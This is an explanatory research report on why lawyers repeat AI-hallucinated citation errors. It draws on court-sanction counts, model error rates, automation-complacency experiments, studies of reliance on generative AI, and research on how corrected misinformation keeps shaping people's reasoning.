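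Courts and opponents also check citations more closely than they used to. The ABA Journal reports that judges have begun to admonish lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' briefs, and that in at least two cases they refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had not raised the errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes a Texas federal court asking for "greater diligence in flagging citation errors" from all parties. Lawyers also have a financial incentive to look, since one who exposes a fake citation can now ask the court to make the other side pay for the time it took. This closer checking would raise the count even if the number of bad filings stayed the same.

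The rate of false citations also depends on the model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with the best one from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

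Such differences can outweigh the effect of anything a lawyer learns. If a lawyer files a brief with 20 AI-written citations and checks none of them, the chance of at least one bad citation is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the model's error rate and errors are independent. That chance is about 22% at an error rate of 1.23% and about 74% at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. A lawyer who switched from the model with the higher error rate to the one with the lower rate would seem to have become much more careful, even while still checking nothing.

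For the same reason, the fall in cases during 2026 is not evidence that people have learned. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.1, so their results don't contradict him. As invented cases become less common, subtler errors may also make up a larger share of those that remain. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters involve a real authority cited for something it does not support, which a reader can miss if they only check that the case exists.

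### Has anyone counted the lawyers who come back?

Pfefferkorn comes closest to measuring how common repetition is. Five lawyers, all in solo or small practices, appear in more than one of her 114 cases. Four appear twice, and the fifth, a family lawyer named William Panichi, drew criticism in four cases within 30 days. These five apparently account for 12 of the cases. Each of the other 102 cases must involve at least one lawyer who appears only once, so at most 5 in 107 lawyers, or just under 5%, appear more than once.

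Pfefferkorn does not say whether the later filings came after notice of errors in the earlier ones, so this does not yet show how often people repeat errors after being caught. Panichi's four cases in a month may all involve briefs he filed before any court had warned him.

Her count also leaves out people who clearly repeated their errors. If someone errs, gets a warning and errs again in the same lawsuit, as the *Mata* lawyers did, she counts only one case. Paul used AI in eight lawsuits but is not among the five, probably because one judge dealt with several of those lawsuits in a single order. Her figure of just under 5% could therefore be too high or too low.

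In *After the Hallucination* (2026), the legal analyst Adam Feldman, who is not the lawyer in the Flycatcher case, reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. He found that serious consequences were substantially more common when the lawyer had repeated the misconduct or added new inaccuracies after being told about the problem. He studied how courts react to such conduct and did not follow each lawyer into later lawsuits.

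Nobody appears to have published a count that follows lawyers from the day they received notice of an error. The nine or so lawyers known to have repeated an error after notice would make up about 1.5% of the 587 US lawyer entries. That share is a minimum, because it includes only lawyers whose judges recorded both the notice and the later repeat.

A real count of repetition would need each lawyer's name, the date of notice, and an equal period of follow-up for everyone. Charlotin's entries list the case and the type of party but not the lawyer's name, so Pfefferkorn had to find the names in court orders and dockets. Of the 587 US lawyer entries in October 2026, 361 were less than ten months old. Rajan took almost a year to err again, so a count made now would miss any lawyer in those 361 entries who takes as long as he did.

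The researcher would then have to find out who is still practising and still uses AI, and how much.

The last requirement is the chance that somebody notices the second error, which is the hardest to get from published decisions. It would be better to check every citation in every brief a caught lawyer filed in the two years after notice, and do the same for similar lawyers with no record, so that the results don't depend on judges and opponents noticing errors. Court filings are mostly public, though the official US federal system charges by the page.

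Software could do the first pass of such an audit. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and had AI agents look for them. Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, found 63% of the planted errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. People would still have to check the flags and work out how many errors the software had missed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose courts catch 500 lawyers with hallucinated citations, and over the next two years catch 20 of them a second time. The observed repeat rate is 4%.

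Now suppose that courts and opponents detect only one repeater in four. Then there were really 80 repeaters, and the true rate is 80/500, or 16%. The general relation is

observed rate = true rate × share of repeaters detected.

Closer scrutiny after a sanction, by contrast, raises the observed rate. A judge who has just fined a lawyer will probably check that lawyer's next brief, and an opponent who looks up the lawyer's name will find the fine. If that raises detection from one repeater in four to four in five, courts catch 64 of the same 80 people. The observed rate rises from 4% to almost 13%, even though nobody's behavior has changed.

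Closer scrutiny of sanctioned lawyers also distorts comparisons with other lawyers. Suppose another 500 lawyers use AI and have never been sanctioned, and 80 of them file a hallucinated citation in the same two years. If courts and opponents notice one in ten, they catch eight lawyers, or 1.6% of the group. They catch 4% of the sanctioned group because they notice one in four. Sanctioned lawyers then appear two and a half times as likely to file a hallucinated citation, even though the same share of each group did so.

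If judges and opponents have a one-in-four chance of catching each bad brief, a lawyer who files three has a 58% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.75³). Habitual repeaters are therefore easier to find than people who repeat the error only once, and the repeaters we read about will tend to be the worst.

The overall repetition rate also counts lawyers who gave up AI. If 200 of the 500 did so, all 80 repeaters come from the remaining 300, and the rate among those who kept using AI is about 27%. This rate is more relevant to overseers, because someone whose job is to review an AI system's output can't avoid that output.

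Even a correct repeat rate would not show whether the lawyers had learned anything. A rate of 16% would be a big improvement if 60% of the 500 would have filed another bad brief without the warning, but no improvement if 16% would have done so anyway. Lawyers who get caught once are probably more careless than average to begin with, so we would expect their repeat rate to exceed other lawyers' error rate even if many of them reformed.

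### Are AI errors repeated unusually often?

Some professionals repeated misconduct after being disciplined long before chatbots existed. Licensing bodies discipline lawyers for neglecting clients or mishandling their money, and doctors for unsafe treatment, and some of them are later disciplined again. If lawyers caught making AI errors repeated them no more often than these professionals reoffend, there would be less reason to look for an explanation specific to how people deal with AI.

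The comparison isn't possible yet because one of the two rates is missing. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 10% of disciplined lawyers are disciplined again. In the worked example, repeat AI errors would seem less common than repeat discipline at the observed rate of 4%, but more common at the true rate of 16%.

The two kinds of record also cover different events. A disciplinary case typically starts with a complaint and goes through an investigation, while an entry in Charlotin's database may record only a judge's warning. Langham counts 59 referrals to disciplinary bodies among the 524 US entries for 2025, and a referral is only a request to investigate. Counting only second disciplinary findings would miss most repeat AI errors, but counting any second mention in a court order would make AI errors look far more persistent than ordinary misconduct, for which a first warning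 often leaves no public record.

Suspension also lowers the ordinary repeat rate, because people who lose their licence can't repeat professional misconduct while suspended, whether or not they have learned anything. But most lawyers in the AI cases are back at work the next day with the same software. A fair test would compare people who stayed in practice, over the same number of years and with the same definition of a second offence.

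## Do people check automation more carefully after it has failed them?

People generally check automation more after it fails, but the extra checking tends to cover only the kind of failure they have already seen. A few people look straight at the evidence and still accept a wrong answer. Court records rarely show how carefully a lawyer checked the next brief after an error, but in a laboratory, researchers can make a machine fail on purpose and log every check a person makes afterwards. They have done this since the early 1990s, often with simulated aircraft, factories and control rooms.

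### Failures that people miss because the automation usually works

In a classic 1993 monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of these misses than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When they had no other task, volunteers caught the misses easily with either kind of automation.

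In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once, which is closer to what happens in ordinary work. Fewer people caught the failure when it happened late in the session than when it happened early.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes such results to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people pay less of it to the machine that seems to be working well. The review found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which suggests that a warning would not be enough.

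Lee and Moray (1992) studied how people responded to actual faults, rather than warnings, in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Their trust in the controllers fell after a fault and then recovered gradually. Lee and Moray proposed that people choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. If so, someone who has lost some trust in the machine will still hand over the task when they trust themselves even less.

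In these studies, though, trust is a rating, and people can lower their rating without checking the automation any more than before. To find out whether people check more, researchers had to record how often they checked.

### Failures met during training

A series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated spacecraft. The participants, mostly engineering students, looked after a life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range and occasionally broke down. When it did, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the likely fault. The operator could accept that diagnosis or test it first by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the log of clicks showed what someone chose to look at before deciding. The operator also had to write down a reading every minute and respond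 to an icon that popped up at random, so checking the diagnosis took time away from these other tasks.

In work published in 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the simulation to test whether trainees should experience the aid's failures or only be told about them. Some of their 24 participants received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. In the test that followed, those who had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

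The participants also faced a wrong diagnosis during the test, and about a fifth of them followed it. These tended to be the people who had checked least throughout. The training reduced under-checking but did not eliminate it. When the aid was silent, the trained group watched the system no more closely than the others did. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still assumed that silence meant all was well.

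In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all 24 of their students that a diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The experimenter went through these students' records with them after each 20-minute unit to make sure they noticed. The researchers later excluded one student who had not followed the instructions.

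The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, and the aid stayed silent at the tenth and thirteenth. At the tenth, 80% of the students who had only been warned let the fault reach an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. At the thirteenth, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had learned from training. The groups were tiny, but the difference at the tenth fault is unlikely to be due to chance.

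The aid correctly raised the alarm at the fourteenth fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students sent the wrong repair order. The proportion was almost the same in both groups. By then the aid had already failed every student at least twice, most recently on the previous fault.

The students' earlier checking helps to explain this. Over the first nine faults, they looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to test a diagnosis, whether or not they had experienced silent failures in training. Those who went on to spot the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, and those who followed it had looked at 49%. Missing a silent failure did not predict who would follow a wrong diagnosis. The students had learned that the aid sometimes stays silent but not that it is sometimes wrong, although they had been told this before they began.

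Bahner and colleagues interpret this fairly generously, as a sign that people can tell the reliable parts of a system from the unreliable ones. Judging each part separately makes sense when the parts are independent, but it works badly if one weakness causes several kinds of error. As Garner feared, a lawyer who has learned to check that every case exists may still not read what the cases say. The Berlin results suggest that he was right to worry, though they did not come from tests of lawyers.

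Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) added a week's delay between training and testing. They trained 45 people on a similar simulation with automation that was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to misses. People who had trained with the miss-prone automation were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis in the test, much like participants in the Berlin study. The groups also had different levels of trust after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

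### How long does the extra care last?

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) provides the best evidence that one failure can have a lasting effect. In the study, 88 engineering students used the spacecraft simulation. All were told that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before accepting it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses in a row over half an hour, or 20 over two hours, before a final wrong one.

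Two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Among the students who worked for the full two hours, those with an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed before accepting a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. There was no sign that this difference shrank as the number of correct diagnoses increased.

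This result appears to be strong evidence that people learn from being caught out, but it rests on only 11 errors. If one person in each group had acted differently, the split would have been eight to three, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. If a lawyer's error rate fell by three quarters after one bad experience and stayed there, there would be much less repetition to explain. But the students checked almost everything even without a failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who start by checking nothing, as Rajan did.

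The students also found out about the early failure quickly, because a wrong repair order leaves the alarm on and the operator has to keep the system going by hand until a correct repair is done. But a lawyer may hear about a false citation weeks after filing it, from an opponent with a motive to exaggerate. Nobody in the simulation faced a fine or a newspaper article, which might make the lesson weaker than in court or easier to take in.

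Reichenbach and colleagues expected two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so people check the aid less. Because the advice is nearly always right, checking less does no visible harm, and they check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and people check more. The researchers found good evidence that failures have a strong effect, but less evidence that people gradually become careless. Six of 22 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did after 20 correct ones. If correct advice had made the students careless, more of them should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

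Two hours is also a short time for people to become careless. Rajan's second error came almost a year after his first fine, and all of these experiments were much shorter.

### Looking without seeing

Click logs can't show whether someone took in a reading they opened. To find out, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked what the student had just looked at.

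Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four of those students could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the screen had shown a flow far below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

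In a related experiment from the same laboratory, 18 of 42 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. The fault was easy to identify without the aid, and 13 of 14 students working that way got it right. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

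Someone who has been caught can adopt a checking routine, carry it out every time, and still pass the next error because they are no longer really reading. From the outside, they seem to have learned from the mistake. If a court asked such a lawyer to certify that every citation "has been verified as accurate", the lawyer could truthfully sign. In the Berlin experiments, a minority of all the students checked without really reading, but this accounted for roughly half of the cases in which someone followed a wrong diagnosis.

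### Why do other people drop the tool altogether?

In forecasting research, people seem to become more wary of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts, including wrong ones, before asking whether to tie their pay to its forecasts or to a human's (in most of the studies, their own). People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, summarise this "algorithm aversion" as losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They discuss it alongside research by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid followed its wrong advice nearly every time.

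Lawyers go back to chatbots whose errors have embarrassed them in front of a judge, which is surprising if people quickly abandon tools that err. Several differences between the experiments might explain this.

Whether people check automation more carefully after it fails depends partly on whether they can see the error. The forecasting experiments showed participants the algorithm's mistakes. At work, many errors go unnoticed, so people can't learn from them. Errors that match a person's own are especially hard to see. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's suggestion. The experts followed the AI more when its suggestion was close to their own mistaken estimate, and agreement generally made them more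 confident. The same paper describes an experiment by Rosenbacke on ear infections, in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Those cases made up two thirds of all the errors.

Much everyday complacency probably arises because people don't see the automation's errors. But that can't explain why three quarters of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis right after seeing the aid fail, or why Paul kept filing invented cases after an opponent had pointed them out.

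How easily people can stop using the automation may matter more. In the forecasting experiments, people could drop the algorithm by choosing the human forecasts, usually their own. In the spacecraft simulation, the aid supplied a diagnosis for each fault it detected, and people who didn't use it had to work out the fault by hand while doing two other tasks. A lawyer who gives up the chatbot has to do the research. Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence fits all three situations, because people stop using a tool when they have an alternative they trust more. It would also explain why a lawyer who feels short of time, or unsure of the law on sanctions, returns to a tool that has already failed. But none of these experiments varied how hard it was to stop using the automation while holding everything else constant, so this remains a plausible guess.

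How much work the tool saves is hard to separate from how hard it is to stop using it. Some direct evidence on the work saved comes from the Berlin laboratory, where students looked at 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91.1% for those that took the most effort to check. With the most highly automated version of the aid, they tended to skip the part of the check that involved operating the controls. These drops are modest, but the students were fresh from training and a complete check took only a few clicks, much less time than reading 20 court decisions.

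The studies also differ in what they measure. The forecasting studies record whether people choose the tool, while the spacecraft studies record how they check it once they have it. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears if choosing and checking can change independently, and Reichenbach and colleagues found a case where they seem to. Students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure, then gradually recovered over the next ten correct diagnoses to slightly below the level of students who had seen no failure. As their trust recovered, they kept checking the aid just as thoroughly.

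After a tool fails, people may regain trust in it and still keep the habit of checking it, which would be encouraging. But they could equally well stay suspicious of it for months and accept its output every time.

### Do the older findings hold for language models and medical AI?

Findings about tools like the spacecraft aid might not apply to language models. The aid gave one short diagnosis at a time, which a trained operator could check against a handful of readings. A language model produces pages of fluent text on any subject, and the mistakes could be anywhere in it.

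In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, depending on their group. To keep participants paying attention, the researchers paid them ten cents for each correct guess about whether the tool would succeed.

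Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. People do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, because a higher bid never raises the price and a lower one only risks missing a good deal.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. So people rely less on generative AI when they have seen it fail more, as the older research would predict, but the effect is surprisingly small. If the tool went on failing at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 cents to the group that saw one error and 0.5 × 50 = 25 cents to the group that saw five. The bids fell by only six cents, compared with this 20-cent fall in value. The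 comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do it well. That would lower all the bids and might also reduce the differences between them.

People bid about the same whether the tool had failed at easy diagrams or hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a gap that could easily be chance. Failing at easy diagrams did lower people's general opinion of how useful AI is slightly more than failing at hard ones. Here again, what people thought of a tool didn't quite match what they did with it.

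The experiment can't show how a first error affects people, because every participant saw at least one. It also didn't measure checking, since participants decided only whether to use the tool. The researchers withheld the results of participants' own attempts until the end to keep them from learning during the task. That was reasonable for a study of how error patterns affect demand, but to understand repeat errors, we need to know what people learn as they go.

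Medical studies come closer to real professional work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) further analysed the same 28 pathology experts. The AI suggestions improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%, so pathologists using a modern AI system seem about as prone to this error as doctors using older software.

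Half of the estimates had a time limit. The limit did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied on the AI more. More experienced experts relied on it less.

These figures describe how much people rely on AI on average. To show learning, a study would have to follow the same person from one suggestion to the next and mark the point at which they find out that one was wrong. The tools for this exist. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

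weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway towards it. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved a little over halfway.

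Tracking how much weight people give an AI's suggestions before and after a disclosed error would show how far reliance falls and how many good suggestions it takes to restore it. Anthis and colleagues mention a roughly similar study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, which tracked how trust recovered after an AI system gave wrong answers to maths and trivia questions. That system made multiple-choice recommendations, which are very different from a legal brief or a patient's notes.

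Even measured perfectly, the weight of advice can't show whether people check more carefully after an error. If the pathologist's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the pathologist may have started to count cells more carefully, or may be discounting everything the AI suggests, good or bad. To tell these apart, a study would need to mix right and wrong suggestions after the error. Someone who checks will keep accepting the right ones and reject more of the wrong ones, while someone who has only lost trust will rely less on both and lose some of the tool's benefit.

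The older finding that people rely on automation less after seeing it make errors has been tested with generative AI and appears to hold, though the drop is mild. Whether people then check the next output better, and for how long, matters most for repeat errors, but the evidence on this still comes mainly from students looking after a simulated spacecraft.

### Losing trust and checking the next output

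People often treat "I don't trust it any more" as the lesson of an AI error. Each possible reaction can be judged by how it would change the number of errors. If a lawyer puts 100 AI-written citations into briefs each year without checking any, and 5% of them are false (both numbers are invented), the briefs will contain five false citations a year.

If the lawyer loses trust and uses the AI half as often, the number of false citations that get through falls to 2.5 a year. If the lawyer blames the chatbot and switches to one with a 2% error rate, it falls to 2. If the lawyer keeps using the old chatbot as much as before, but opens every case and catches nine false citations in ten, it falls to 0.5. Only in the third case has the lawyer learned to verify, and the lawyer may still trust the chatbot as much as before.

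Rajan lost some trust after his first fine, at least enough to think that a chatbot's citations needed checking, but he then used another program to check them. If researchers had asked him in a 2025 survey whether he trusted ChatGPT less than before, his answer would very likely have suggested that he had learned his lesson. It would have been more useful to ask him which cases in his latest motion he had opened, and what they said.

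## Why does corrected information go on shaping what people do?

People can remember a correction, accept it, and still reason from the information it was meant to replace. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) contrast this effect with the view that people hold false beliefs only because they lack the facts. A judge who lists a lawyer's false citations may therefore not stop people from relying on them.

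### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration is a set of experiments in Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). University of Michigan undergraduates read a booklet of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fourth message, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. In the fifth, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next few messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, the same investigator reports that the closet had been empty.

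The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Half of the main questions were about facts from the messages. The others, such as what could have caused the explosions, required some reasoning. A student who answered "gas cylinders" was relying on information the investigator had withdrawn.

In the conference paper *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), students read a series of messages about a fire, including a false report that paint and gas had been carelessly stored in a closet. Some read the correction immediately after the false report, and others read it six messages later. Those corrected immediately gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with the paint and gas having caused the fire, and those corrected later gave 3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The immediate correction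 therefore worked no better than the later one, at least in a story that takes a few minutes to read. Students who had read from the start that the closet was empty gave only 1.3 such answers. More than 90% of each corrected group recalled the correction, and excluding the few who didn't left the pattern unchanged.

The other conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), tested whether a better correction would help. Students who never saw a correction gave, on average, 4.32 answers that fitted the paint and gas explanation, and those who learned only that the closet was empty gave 4.14. A third group also learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which pointed to arson. They gave 2.60, not far above the 2.10 from students who read about the arson but never heard of the paint.

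Even though they had a new explanation for the fire, people in the arson group still mentioned the paint or gas roughly three times each, about as often as everyone else who had read about it.

Direct questions can miss this kind of influence. In another of the 1993 experiments, Johnson and Seifert asked students directly what was responsible for the fire, and only 13% across all the groups named the paint and gas. But nearly two thirds mentioned them somewhere in their answers without adding that the report was wrong. Similarly, a lawyer may sincerely tell a judge "I accept that this case does not exist" and still argue as if the law were what the case supposedly held.

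The 1993 result makes plain corrections look almost useless, which is probably too pessimistic. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran the arson experiment online with 78 American adults. The plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but they couldn't tell whether the arson explanation reduced them any further. Their corrected groups had only 21 and 25 people, so the question remains open. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness…*, a later study of the same effect, reports that a correction usually helps but often leaves people relying on the false information more than if they had never heard it.

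### How large is the effect?

Estimates of how much influence false information keeps after a correction vary enormously. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove this influence. The remaining effect was tiny, with a correlation of 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Roughly, the average corrected person would rely on the false information more than 54% of people who had never heard it, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

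*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, covers a similar number of people and estimates the false information's remaining influence at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. By that estimate, the average corrected person would rely on the false information more than about 77% to 86% of people who had never heard it do. The two teams probably included different experiments and compared the groups differently. Researchers still disagree about related estimates, and in a reply to critics, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended an earlier finding that attempts to correct misinformation about science are, on average, unsuccessful.

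We can therefore probably say that the effect exists, but not that it is generally large. The conditions that strengthen it may matter more here than its average size. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when time passed before the correction. They work better when they come from whoever supplied the false information. In court, the correction usually comes from an opponent or a judge, not from the chatbot that supplied the citation, and it comes weeks after the lawyer has drafted, reread and signed the brief.

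The layout of a correction seems to matter less. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) report in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that starting with the myth or the fact makes little difference. So judges probably can't fix the problem by rearranging their lists of false citations.

### A gap in the story, or a correction that doesn't come to mind

Psychologists have two main explanations, which *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares. In one, people understand an event by building a mental model, a connected account of what caused what. The paint and gas explain the oily smoke, the explosions and the fumes. If a correction removes them without offering another cause, the reader is left with three unexplained facts, and may find a complete account that is partly false easier to use than a true one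 with a gap.

The arson result supports this explanation, because the correction worked better when it came with another cause. So does an experiment in which Johnson and Seifert moved the paint and gas to a shop across the street, where they couldn't have caused the fire. Of the students who read that version, 80% could say what the shop sold, but the group gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted the paint and gas. Students who had read that the materials were in the closet, and then that they weren't, gave 3.40. For people to use the false detail, it had to explain something as well as be remembered.

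The other explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. It stays in memory and competes with the false report, which has its effect when it comes to mind and the correction doesn't. The high recall rates in the warehouse experiments don't rule this out, because Johnson and Seifert measured recall partly by asking whether the messages had contained any corrections. A student may remember the investigator's second message when asked about it, but not think of it when asked why the smoke was oily. The two explanations are also compatible, since people are more likely to think of the paint when they have nothing else to explain the smoke.

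The two explanations have different implications for a lawyer who is told that a case doesn't exist. If the problem is a gap in the lawyer's mental model, the correction removes the support for an argument but leaves the argument in place. The lawyers in *Couvrette* who deleted fake cases but kept the claims those cases had supported did roughly what this explanation predicts. If the problem is retrieval, the lawyer needs to remember the judge's correction later, while drafting the next brief.

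### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The warehouse students had no personal stake in the fire. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) studied something people care about more, their own ability. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores, some high and some low. The experimenters then explained that the scores had nothing to do with the students' answers. Even so, students who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than those with low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

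A common explanation is that people who receive a result start to think of reasons why it would be true. A student with a high score may recall having always been a good judge of character, and that memory remains after the score turns out to be fake. *Debunking* reports a similar pattern for corrections in general, which were weaker when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false information. Finding reasons is part of a lawyer's job, and a lawyer who has spent an afternoon explaining why an invented precedent decides the case has built reasons that don't depend on whether the precedent exists.

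Belief perseverance may also affect what lawyers think of their own checking. Suppose a lawyer has filed 30 AI-assisted briefs without complaint and concludes that they have a good eye for a bad citation. Then they miss one in the 31st, which shows that they don't, and that the earlier briefs got through because the AI was right or because nobody looked. Based on the suicide-note study, we would expect some of the lawyer's confidence to survive. Nobody seems to have tested this with lawyers, though, and one real failure may be more persuasive than an experimenter's explanation.

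### Confident errors are easy to correct, but they come back

In tests of general knowledge, the errors people are surest of are the easiest to correct, a finding known as the hypercorrection effect. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer is surprised by the right one, pays attention, and tends to remember it.

Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested whether corrections last. They asked people science questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them the correct answers. Half retook the test immediately and half a week later. Both groups corrected more of their high-confidence errors than their low-confidence ones. But the group tested after a week corrected fewer errors overall, and when people in that group had forgotten the right answer, they were more likely to return to their original error if they had been confident of it. An error that someone has believed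 for years is presumably well learned, and learning the right answer doesn't erase it.

Belief in a corrected claim can return in the same way. First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation*, an explainer for journalists, warns that even effective corrections can wear off within a week. In a 2023 paper, Swire-Thompson and other colleagues linked the return of belief to people forgetting that the claim was false.

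This could matter for Rajan, whose second error came almost a year after his fine. He was almost completely confident when he made his first error, so he should have learned a lot from the correction and been at risk of forgetting it later. But he still remembered it, because otherwise he would have had no reason to check his new citations with a second AI tool.

### People who absorbed an AI's errors

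All these experiments used false information from people or documents. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied errors from a supposed AI system and what people did after it was switched off.

Their participants looked at squares made of 2,500 dark and light cells, which the researchers presented as tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant the patient had the disease, and for the other half it was the reverse. Everyone practised until they could apply their rule.

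Some participants then saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light. People working without the AI usually classified these ten correctly, so participants could usually have seen that the label was wrong by looking at the sample.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online did the same task, then all classified 25 more samples without AI. In this second phase, people who had worked with the AI misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, while those who had never had it misclassified 5%.

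In the third experiment, 197 people each had the AI's help for half the task. Those who had it first misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples with its help and 33% after it was switched off, a drop small enough to be chance. Those who started alone misclassified only 7%, but that rose to 37% once the AI gave them wrong advice, even though they had already done 40 samples well without it.

People may repeat an AI's errors because they are slow to start looking carefully again, or because they have learned its rule. To help distinguish these explanations, Vicente and Matute included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.72 of these five samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for those who had not used it yet. Guessing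 would average 2.5. Inattention wouldn't obviously push people toward the AI's bias, so they had probably learned something from the AI and applied it to new cases.

Most participants also said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making errors (81% in the third experiment, and 58% of those with the AI in the second). But nobody told them which of their own answers were wrong, so the experiments show how people absorb an AI's errors, but not whether they keep making them after a correction.

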